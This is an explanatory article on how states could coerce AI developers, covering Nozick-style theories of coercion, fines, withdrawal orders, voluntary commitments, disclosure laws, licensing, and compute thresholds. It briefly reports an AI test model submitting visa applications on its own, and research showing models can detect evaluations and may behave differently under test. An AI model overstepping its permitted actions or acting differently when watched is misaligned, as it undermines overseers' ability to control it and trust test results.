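# Coercion in AI governance: how states enforce licences, training approvals and capability limits

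## What makes an AI rule coercive

Coercion in AI governance is the use of state power to make companies that develop AI follow rules they might otherwise break. The state can threaten a penalty, such as a fine or a prison term, or take direct physical control, such as by cutting the electricity to a data centre. The usual legal tool is a licence, which a developer must obtain before it can lawfully carry out a given activity. The main alternative to coercion is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no statute requires a developer to make or keep. American legislators have recently moved towards coercion. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills under consideration in early December 2026. None is law, but each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

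Suppose such a law one day forbids a particular training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. A developer has the money, engineers and chips for the run and wants to start it anyway. What would stop the developer?

Many firms obey the law on principle, so a written statute is enough to stop them. For the rest, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* quotes Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition and greed without fear of some power behind them. Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off or by physically removing the alternative. An AI rule coerces a determined developer when the developer holds off because it expects to end up worse off by going ahead, or because it can't go ahead after losing its power supply or chips.

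### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most modern philosophy on the subject descends from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which tried to state exactly when one party coerces another. With the state and the developer put into a simplified version of Nozick's conditions, the state coerces the developer into not training when all of these hold:

- The state aims to keep the developer from choosing to start the run.
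- The state sends the developer a message.
- According to the message, the state will respond to a run in a way that makes starting it less attractive than holding off.
- The developer finds the message credible.
- The developer does not start the run.
- Part of its reason is to make the announced response less likely.

A company that never planned a restricted training run, or dropped one because the model looked unprofitable, complies with the law without being coerced by it. Full compliance is therefore weak evidence that a rule is coercive.

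Credibility also matters, and a threat can be credible without the power to carry it out. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university ethics handout, gives two cases. A successful bluff coerces even though the bluffer could never have followed through. A would-be bank robber who does not know that the police will catch him is unfree to rob the bank, but nobody has coerced him. A regulator's secret ability to detect illegal training therefore deters no one until developers hear of it.

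If a developer trains a model despite the rule and pays the fine, then on Nozick's account it was not coerced, because the threat failed. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond and others distinguish coercion, which succeeds, from coerciveness, which is a quality of the attempt. Lamond's distinction works better for judging laws, because it allows a statute to be coercive even when some companies defy it.

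Deciding whether a rule is coercive then requires distinguishing threats from offers. Nozick's test compares the proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer otherwise.

A fine is easy to classify as a threat because it takes money that a company would normally keep. Sen. Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would require federal testing of the most powerful models and fine companies at least $1,000,000 for each day of non-compliance.

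A government contract is normally an offer. If a defence ministry offers to buy a developer's model on condition that the developer first submits it to official tests, a developer that declines is no worse off than before. Some philosophers think an offer can be so hard to refuse that it coerces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the example of highway money that a government grants only to states that pass particular laws.

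If the contract has run for three years and the ministry says it will cancel unless the developer accepts the tests, it is disputed whether this is a threat. By Nozick's test it is, because the payments have become the normal course of events. Nozick thought that a drug dealer who has regularly sold to an addict, and one day will sell only if the addict beats someone up, is making a threat. The handout on Nozick questions this, since a shop that raises the price of bread after a year is making a worse offer, and perhaps the dealer has also only changed the terms.

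Harry Frankfurt proposed a different baseline, described in a companion handout, *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026): how the recipient would have fared without the proposer. Without the ministry there would have been no contract, so cancelling it looks like ending an offer. Frankfurt made an exception for a proposer who has the recipient in his power. For this exception to apply, the recipient must depend on the proposer for a benefit he cannot readily get elsewhere, losing it must do him serious harm, and what the proposer asks in return must be unfair or improper. A large developer with millions of private customers would fail at least the dependence condition. A small developer whose income all comes from one ministry might meet it, and the question would then be whether safety testing is an improper thing to ask.

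Licences raise the same difficulty about what is normal. A developer that has always trained as it pleased will see a refused approval as a loss, while an official who starts from the new statute will see an approval as a benefit that the state grants. Nozick's best-known example has a similar ambiguity. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick applied whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The choice of baseline matters less for licences, because the coercive part is the penalty for training without one, which is a threat on either baseline.

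Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion has to be wrongful. Alan Wertheimer held that a threat coerces only if it would leave people worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. On that view, a fair fine under a fair law might not be coercion. The philosopher Kiener, in *Coercion*, reports the reply that an officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman just as a robber coerces his victim, and that political philosophers often call state force coercion whatever its moral quality. This morally neutral usage is better for studying enforcement, because calling a licensing law coercive then leaves open whether it is a good idea.

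### From information orders to prison

The measures a state can use range roughly from mild to harsh. Information orders, which compel developers to hand over facts, are at the mild end. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, contained one. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that it directed the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, security and safety test results. The order appears to have relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information in the interest of national defence. Complying with an information order takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but the harsher measures depend on such orders because officials cannot punish a training run they do not know about.

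A fine takes a company's money but leaves it able to continue the forbidden activity. A hundred days of non-compliance with Hawley's bill would cost at least $100 million, which a rich company could treat as a business expense. Its decision would depend on the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the state catches and punishes the breach.

A court injunction is an order from a judge to do, or stop doing, a specific thing. It removes any doubt about what the law requires of the company. Defying it is contempt of court, which a judge can punish with further fines or jail.

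The next measure is withdrawal, where the state makes a developer take a model out of use, as the US Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Legislators want clearer powers to do this. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest of the three December bills, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders. That power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

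Seizure and power cut-off go further, because officials can take the chips, or the utility can disconnect the building, without the developer's cooperation. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes a similar power. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bill would also work as a permit system for advanced AI development and require developers to give the agency complete access to their data centres.

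Under the same bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which its sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Wilkins adds that the bill could bar individual employees from the industry for ten years. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill that would make it a crime, with possible prison terms, to develop AI able to neutralise or evade human authorities. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law.

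The ranking is rough. An order to reveal trade secrets can harm a company more than a small fine, and a company would probably rather lose one model than be dissolved. But the milder measures depend on the harsher ones. A company that ignores an information order gets a fine. If it ignores the fine, a court can take its assets, and officers who obstruct the court can go to jail. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that the defining feature of law is that officials carry out its sanctions against a person's will, and by physical force if the person resists.

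### Deterrence and prevention

Some measures deter a breach by attaching a penalty to it, while others prevent it by making it impossible. Fines, injunctions and the prospect of prison deter. A withdrawal order also deters rather than prevents, because the developer's own staff have to switch the model off, and they do so for fear of the consequences. Seizing the developer's chips prevents a breach, at least until the developer finds others.

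Nozick's conditions cover only deterrence, which works through the developer's choice, and leave out plain force. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls this the "pressure" approach and contrasts it with an older view of coercion as enforcement, which focuses on the coercer's power over what others are able to do. Prison shows why the older view has some appeal, since inmates stay inside partly because escape carries a penalty and partly because there is a wall. J. R. Lucas pointed out in 1966 that imprisonment would still frustrate a defiant person even if nobody thought of it as a punishment.

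Deterrence requires little enforcement when it works, because a threat that everyone believes never has to be carried out. It fails with a developer that expects to escape notice or that values the model above any penalty the state can impose, as a company might if it were convinced that it was months from a technology worth trillions. Prevention does not depend on what the developer wants or believes, but officials have to know where the machines are and be able to reach them. It can also disrupt others, since cutting the power to a shared data centre stops every other tenant's lawful work. Even then, training may resume, because developers save copies of a half-trained model at intervals, and anyone who holds the latest copy can continue with other chips in another building.

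### Where a state can step in

A model consists mainly of weights, a huge list of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets the weights by having computers process large amounts of text and other data and repeatedly make small adjustments until the model's output improves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce, and frontier models as the most capable of them.

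The usual measure of that computing power is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A specialised AI chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to complete 10^26 of them. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, 32,000 such chips would finish in about three months. That many chips need a data centre, a building that houses them and supplies them with electricity and cooling. A run of that size is hard to hide in an ordinary office. The finished weights are easier to hide because they are a file, perhaps a terabyte or so for a large model, and will fit on a portable drive.

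LawAI divides government oversight of AI into oversight of hardware, of the creation of models and of their spread. The earliest point at which a state can intervene is therefore the sale of chips. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and refusing a sale is a direct form of prevention. But the same chips are also used for harmless work, and buyers who already have them can use them for years. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Senate, would instead halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law.

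The state can also act at the training stage, by requiring approval before each run starts or by halting a run under way. There may be nothing to recall at that point. After training, the state can order the weights deleted, but it can enforce the order only for the copies it knows about.

Developers use new models internally before releasing them to customers, and a model that its developer cannot control could do harm at that stage. The big companies themselves admit that they may not be able to control the increasingly powerful models they are building, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A rule that required approval only for release would come too late to prevent such harm. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, another of the three bills, would require approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators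 test models before internal use as well as before release.

A developer can release a model in two ways, and the choice greatly affects enforcement. If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets users send requests to them, it can comply with a later withdrawal order by closing off access, though this doesn't undo any damage already done. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run them on private machines, modify them and pass them on. A court can fine the developer afterwards, jail its officers and dissolve the company, but none of this stops the existing copies from working.

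A penalty for publishing a model can protect the public from that model only if it deters the developer beforehand. Punishing the developer afterwards may deter the next one, but it cannot retrieve the published model. This is the strongest reason for requiring approval before publication, and how strong it is depends on how much harm publication could do. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and in some cases potentially irreversible harms, but add that experts disagree about how likely these are. Existing American export law is of little help because, as LawAI notes, it generally does not cover software that its maker has made freely available to the public.

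## Choosing between voluntary commitments, disclosure duties and licences

Suppose a developer has publicly promised that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks before it is released. The test takes six weeks. A rival is about to launch a similar model, so the developer skips the test and releases its own model on schedule.

If a developer releases a model without running a test it promised to run, the possible responses depend on the legal form of the promise. If it was only a voluntary commitment, the developer has broken its word but not necessarily any law. Under a disclosure duty, which legally requires the developer to publish or report something, the developer may have broken the law by misdescribing what it did. If release required a licence and the licence required the test, the release was unlawful, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

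### Voluntary commitments since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more signed that September, and Apple in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, which means having people attack them in search of dangerous behaviour, and protecting unreleased weights from theft. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

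A more ambitious set of promises followed in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish how they would measure and limit severe risks from their models. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that in the extreme the companies had committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. On paper this is close to what a training approval would achieve, except that each company judges for itself whether its mitigations are sufficient. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that four more companies signed later and that twelve companies have published a safety policy.

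On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a two-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The White House has called it both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

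Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. The accord also had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a developer that skips its cyberattack test could still meet every deadline.

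Voluntary commitments let companies try different methods, and a government can get them much faster than it can pass a law. The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI went from signature to its first deadlines in about three months. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Governments also keep asking for more promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several of the same companies signed ten principles for responsible development in early December, after a meeting with King Charles III.

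If a developer breaks a voluntary commitment, customers can leave, employees can resign and journalists can embarrass it. Officials can complain, and sometimes they issue warnings. In October 2026 the leaders of Trump's AI task force told companies that late reporting of incidents and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the warning to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

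The task force named no penalty, and its first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so its warning falls short of Nozick's conditions for coercion. But the companies knew that the Commerce Department had made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, and they may have feared something similar. The administration's separate, unpublished "voluntary framework" for early government access to models leaves them with the same uncertainty. A company can keep a legally voluntary commitment partly out of fear, but neither it nor the public can tell which breaches the government would punish.

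### What companies did after promising

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material that each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

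The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, and Apple, the last to sign, 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The promise closest to the skipped test was red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that theirs covered all the kinds of risk the commitments listed.

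A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have done the work without publishing anything, and it has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking and related measures, but many of them made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to watermark. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising. Still, more than a year after 15 of the 16 companies had signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

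*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) points out that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google had committed to publish such information, and it published a card some weeks later. The delay doesn't prove that Google had skipped any tests, but users could not tell whether it had, and the commitment gave no regulator the power to demand an answer.

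A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Ayobami notes that a later version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival reached or came close to a dangerous capability without adequate protections. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This may well be right, and Anthropic announced the change openly. But if a company can withdraw a promise when competition intensifies, the promise gives the least protection when the company is most tempted to skip a test.

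The chemical industry tried self-regulation over a longer period. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes with no sanctions for members who ignored them. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that firms with higher toxic emissions than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

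King and Lenox thought that, without sanctions, firms could benefit from Responsible Care's reputation while leaving the work to others. The AI commitments do not seem to have attracted the worst performers as that programme did. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, against 45% for the next eight. But nobody can currently repeat King and Lenox's comparison for AI, because it depended on a 1986 federal law that required factories to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners had joined the programme. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

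### Making a promise enforceable

Existing law can sometimes turn a published promise into an enforceable one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has used this law against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies that no statute required.

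If the developer's website still tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, the skipped test makes that statement false, and the FTC could open a case. It would have to argue that the claim mattered to customers, which is easier if they are hospitals than if they are students using the model for homework. A deception case is much harder to make against a company that says only that it aims to test its models, or that it may revise its policy. A first case tends to end with an order to stop the deception, and the company is usually fined only if it disobeys.

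State attorneys general can bring similar cases, and investors can sue a company that misled them about its safety practices. Enforcement depends on someone choosing to bring a case. Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

A statute can deal with the problem more directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. If a developer's framework includes the outside test, skipping the test breaches the statute, and the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty without finding a misled customer. But the developer keeps a good deal of control, because it can write a vague framework, or change a strict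 one as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Legislators have struggled over whether to require the outside test itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, follows the requirement through several state legislatures. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. New York's included it in the first version of the RAISE Act but dropped it after fierce opposition. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in SB 315. So a developer whose framework doesn't mention the test can skip it in California or New York if it discloses this, but not in Illinois.

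Employees may be the only people who know that a company skipped a test, so the effect of these laws depends partly on whether they can safely report it. CSIS finds whistleblower protections in most of the nine texts, but not in the RAISE Act or the Seoul commitments.

Under a disclosure duty, enforcement also still comes after the model's release. The attorney general may not learn of a breach until months later, and the penalty does not take the model off the market. This is acceptable for most products because a court can make the company pay for the damage. It is less satisfactory for a model that could help someone attack a power grid in the first week after its release.

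### Permission before release

Under a licence requirement, the developer has to apply and wait for approval before releasing a model. If it has not done the required test, the regulator rejects its application as incomplete. If it releases the model anyway, officials only need to show that the model is available and that they never approved it. They do not have to prove that it is dangerous or that anyone was misled.

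China has had a permission system for generative AI since August 2023. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing public opinion must first complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials examine the service and the company waits for their acceptance before launching, so the procedure is more than a disclosure duty, although its Chinese name means "filing".

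Technical guidance from 2024 sets out how a company should test its model beforehand. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. If a company launches a service without registering, officials can order it to suspend the service and can have foreign services blocked.

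The Chinese system shows that a government can require permission before release without halting its AI industry, since Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. It is weaker evidence on whether requiring permission reduces catastrophic risk. Much of the testing concerns political content, including whether answers respect "core socialist values". Political control is a danger wherever officials decide what may be released. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a Chinese developer could train a powerful model and use it internally without an assessment.

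### The case for licensing

OpenAI supported licensing early on. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out a fuller argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Some of its co-authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

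Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate in the ordinary way. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it has built. Nobody can reliably stop a deployed model from causing harm. A model's abilities can also spread quickly through theft, imitation or publication. For these reasons, they called for safety standards, along with registration and reporting to keep officials informed. To enforce compliance, a supervisor could impose penalties, or governments could require licences for releasing, and perhaps for developing, frontier models.

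Competition provides another argument. Imagine two developers that each decide whether to run the six-week test, with these made-up profits:

| | The rival tests | The rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer tests** | 10 each | developer 7, rival 12 |
| **The developer skips** | developer 12, rival 7 | 9 each |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns 2 more by skipping the test. The same is true for the rival, so both skip and earn 9, although both would prefer to test and earn 10. Anthropic described roughly this problem when it dropped its pause commitment. An expected penalty of more than 2 for skipping would make testing the better choice for each developer. Developers might even welcome such a rule, because each could then be careful without falling behind the other.

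The example supports a compulsory test backed by a penalty, but not necessarily a licence. A licence is worth the extra burden mainly where harm could occur before officials can react, or where no realistic penalty would deter the developer. Both may be true of the most capable models, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights.

Binding rules can also hold all developers to the same standard. At present each company writes its own, and Ayobami worries that one company might pause over a model that another would consider safe. Meta's framework, for instance, required new safeguards only if a model had all the abilities needed for a given threat, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. Ayobami compares this with banking before the 2008 crisis, when banks designed their own stress-test scenarios. After a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve gave them all the same scenarios.

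Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to support binding rules later than OpenAI did, and he explains why in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic supported only disclosure duties. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, showed that AI could pose serious risks to cybersecurity.

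Amodei now wants the government to treat frontier models somewhat as it treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could "block or deter" the release of a model with unacceptable risks, or reverse a past release. Developers would also have to protect their weights and report safety incidents promptly.

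It is not entirely clear whether Amodei is describing a licence. His wording could mean a system like aircraft certification, in which airlines may not fly a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it. It would also fit a weaker system in which a developer may release any model it has had tested unless the government objects. Skipping the test is illegal under either system. If the agency takes too long to read the test results, however, certification keeps the model off the market, while the weaker system allows its release.

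### Objections to licensing

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out, and a licence does so directly. A large developer already has lawyers and a testing team, while a start-up would have to pay for both before its first sale. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen compared AI executives who lobby for such barriers to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. Anthropic is open to the same suspicion of backing regulation to keep competitors out, since it intends to give its legislative proposals, in Amodei's words, "substantial financial backing".

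Companies can also capture a regulator after the law has passed. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei chose as his model, let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

A threshold can exempt small developers from licensing, as Altman suggested in 2023. Large developers also do not always want licences. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

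Capture is also a problem for the alternatives to licences. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. With a voluntary commitment, the company helps write the rule and judges its own compliance. The aviation regulator performed badly, but it could ground the 737 MAX and eventually did. Nobody has a comparable power under the 2026 accord.

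Licensing could also delay the release of models. Amodei puts the typical time for a drug to get American or European approval at seven to eight years. Developers replace their models within months, so even a ten-week review could use up much of a model's useful life and make the public wait longer for any benefits. A deadline for reviews would help. Under American merger law, companies notify the government of a large merger and can usually complete it after 30 days unless the government asks for more information. An AI agency could work the same way, but if it had too few staff, it would let some models through without properly examining them.

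Licensing could be especially hard on open models, whose developers publish the weights. If a licence required the developer to be able to withdraw the model or monitor its users, no open model could qualify. Small companies that build on free models would suffer, as would researchers who need the weights to study how models work. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) recommend assessing marginal risk, which is the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. A licensing agency that used this standard could approve most open models and refuse those that add a serious danger. The loss to researchers is easier to justify for those models because nobody can recall published weights.

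A harder objection is that the tests are immature. An agency can stop dangerous models only if it can recognise them. Testers may miss an ability that users later bring out with better instructions or tools. Models can also notice that they are being tested and might behave differently. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Approval based on such tests might reassure the public more than it should. Ayobami accepts that regulators also have less expertise than the companies they would oversee.

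But a developer that decides for itself relies on the same imperfect tests, and it has more to gain from believing a good result. Some licence conditions, such as guarding the weights and reporting incidents, do not depend on knowing what a model can do. Poor tests seem to justify making approvals provisional and easy to revoke. They are also a reason not to refuse a model on thin evidence, because a false alarm could keep a useful and harmless model from the public.

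### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Some of these difficulties come from treating each model as a separate product. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead. The rules would cover a company based on its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research each year. The regulator would look at how the company manages risk across all its work, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and its treatment of staff who raise concerns.

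Governments supervise banks in a similar way. A bank does not ask permission for each loan, but supervisors examine how it lends and can restrict its business if they find serious problems. For the developer that skipped its test, the supervisor would want to know who made the decision, whether the internal safety team objected and whether the company had done the same before. The supervisor could then monitor the whole company more closely or, in a licensing system, withdraw its permission to develop frontier models.

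Regulating the developer would reduce delay, because routine releases would not have to wait for a decision. It would also depend less on any single test. The 2026 accord already largely takes this approach, since an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee are all features of a company. Congress could build on the accord by making them conditions of a licence.

The approach has its own weaknesses. Supervisors who work closely with a company for years may come to share its views. Suspending a company's permission would disrupt its harmless work as well as its dangerous work, so officials might hesitate to do it, and the company would know this. A small company could also build a dangerous model without spending enough to come under the rules, perhaps by copying a larger rival's methods. Legislators could cover such a company by adding a rule for individual models above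 some level of computing power or ability, but they would then have to set that level.

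## Setting the threshold at which approval is required

Suppose a law requires developers to get approval before training "any dangerous model". Neither a developer planning a training run nor an inspector can tell whether the law applies, because the model doesn't exist yet. If the developer goes ahead and the state prosecutes, the two sides will argue at trial about what "dangerous" means.

An enforceable threshold must meet four requirements. Developers must be able to tell before they start whether they will cross it. Outsiders must be able to measure whether they did. Developers must not be able to stay below it and still build the kind of model that worried the legislators. And it must survive a legal challenge, in which the state may have to show that the wording gave fair warning and that the threshold is related to harm. A speed limit meets all four requirements well. Drivers have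 speedometers, the police have radar, the only way to comply is to drive slowly, and faster crashes kill more people.

Nobody has found a measure that works as well for AI. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. The main candidates compare roughly like this:

| Measure | Can the developer know beforehand? | Can an outsider measure it? | Is it hard to game? | Would it stand up in court? |
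|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Yes, within a margin | Yes, with access to records or chips | Partly | Clear number, loose link to danger |
| **Capability** | Only as a forecast | Yes, with access to the model and skilled testers | Partly | Close link to danger, disputable results |
| **Training cost** | Roughly | Only from the accounts | No | Number depends on chip prices |
| **Developer size** | Yes | Yes, from the accounts | Mostly | Clear number, weak link to any one model |

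A threshold based on training cost appeals to legislators because it exempts universities and small companies. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. But the cost of a run changes with the price of computing. A run of 1.2 x 10^26 operations might take about 83 million chip-hours, which would cost about $167 million at $2 per chip-hour but $83 million at $1. A developer that owns its chips could also understate the cost by choosing a low internal price, so the bill required developers to use the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

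Developer size is easier to check. The stricter duties in California's SB 53 apply only to frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid these duties by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary. But a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Revenue is therefore a poor sign of which models are dangerous, though it is a reasonable way to exempt companies that couldn't afford the paperwork.

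### Estimating the compute in a training run

A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, using a simple formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens of training data. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C is about 6ND.

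Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 x (10^11) x (1.5 x 10^13) = 9 x 10^24 FLOP

A larger model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs about 13 times as much:

6 x (5 x 10^11) x (4 x 10^13) = 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP

The European Union's threshold is 10^25 and California's is 10^26. The smaller model is 10% below the EU threshold and far below California's. The larger model is above both, but exceeds California's by only 20%.

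For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many large models now do, N should be the number of parameters in use. If the larger model used only 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, its compute would fall to 1.2 x 10^25, which is above Europe's threshold but well below California's. An official who knew only the model's advertised size would overestimate its compute tenfold.

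### What the European and American lines do

Under the EU AI Act, stricter duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model meets this test mainly by having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law treats compute as evidence of this and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users.

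The provider of a designated model has to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but doesn't need permission before training it. The Commission's guidelines accept a compute estimate that the provider believes is accurate within 30%. With that margin, the smaller model's true figure could be on either side of the threshold, so it would be hard to punish a provider that honestly estimated 9 x 10^24 and didn't notify the Commission.

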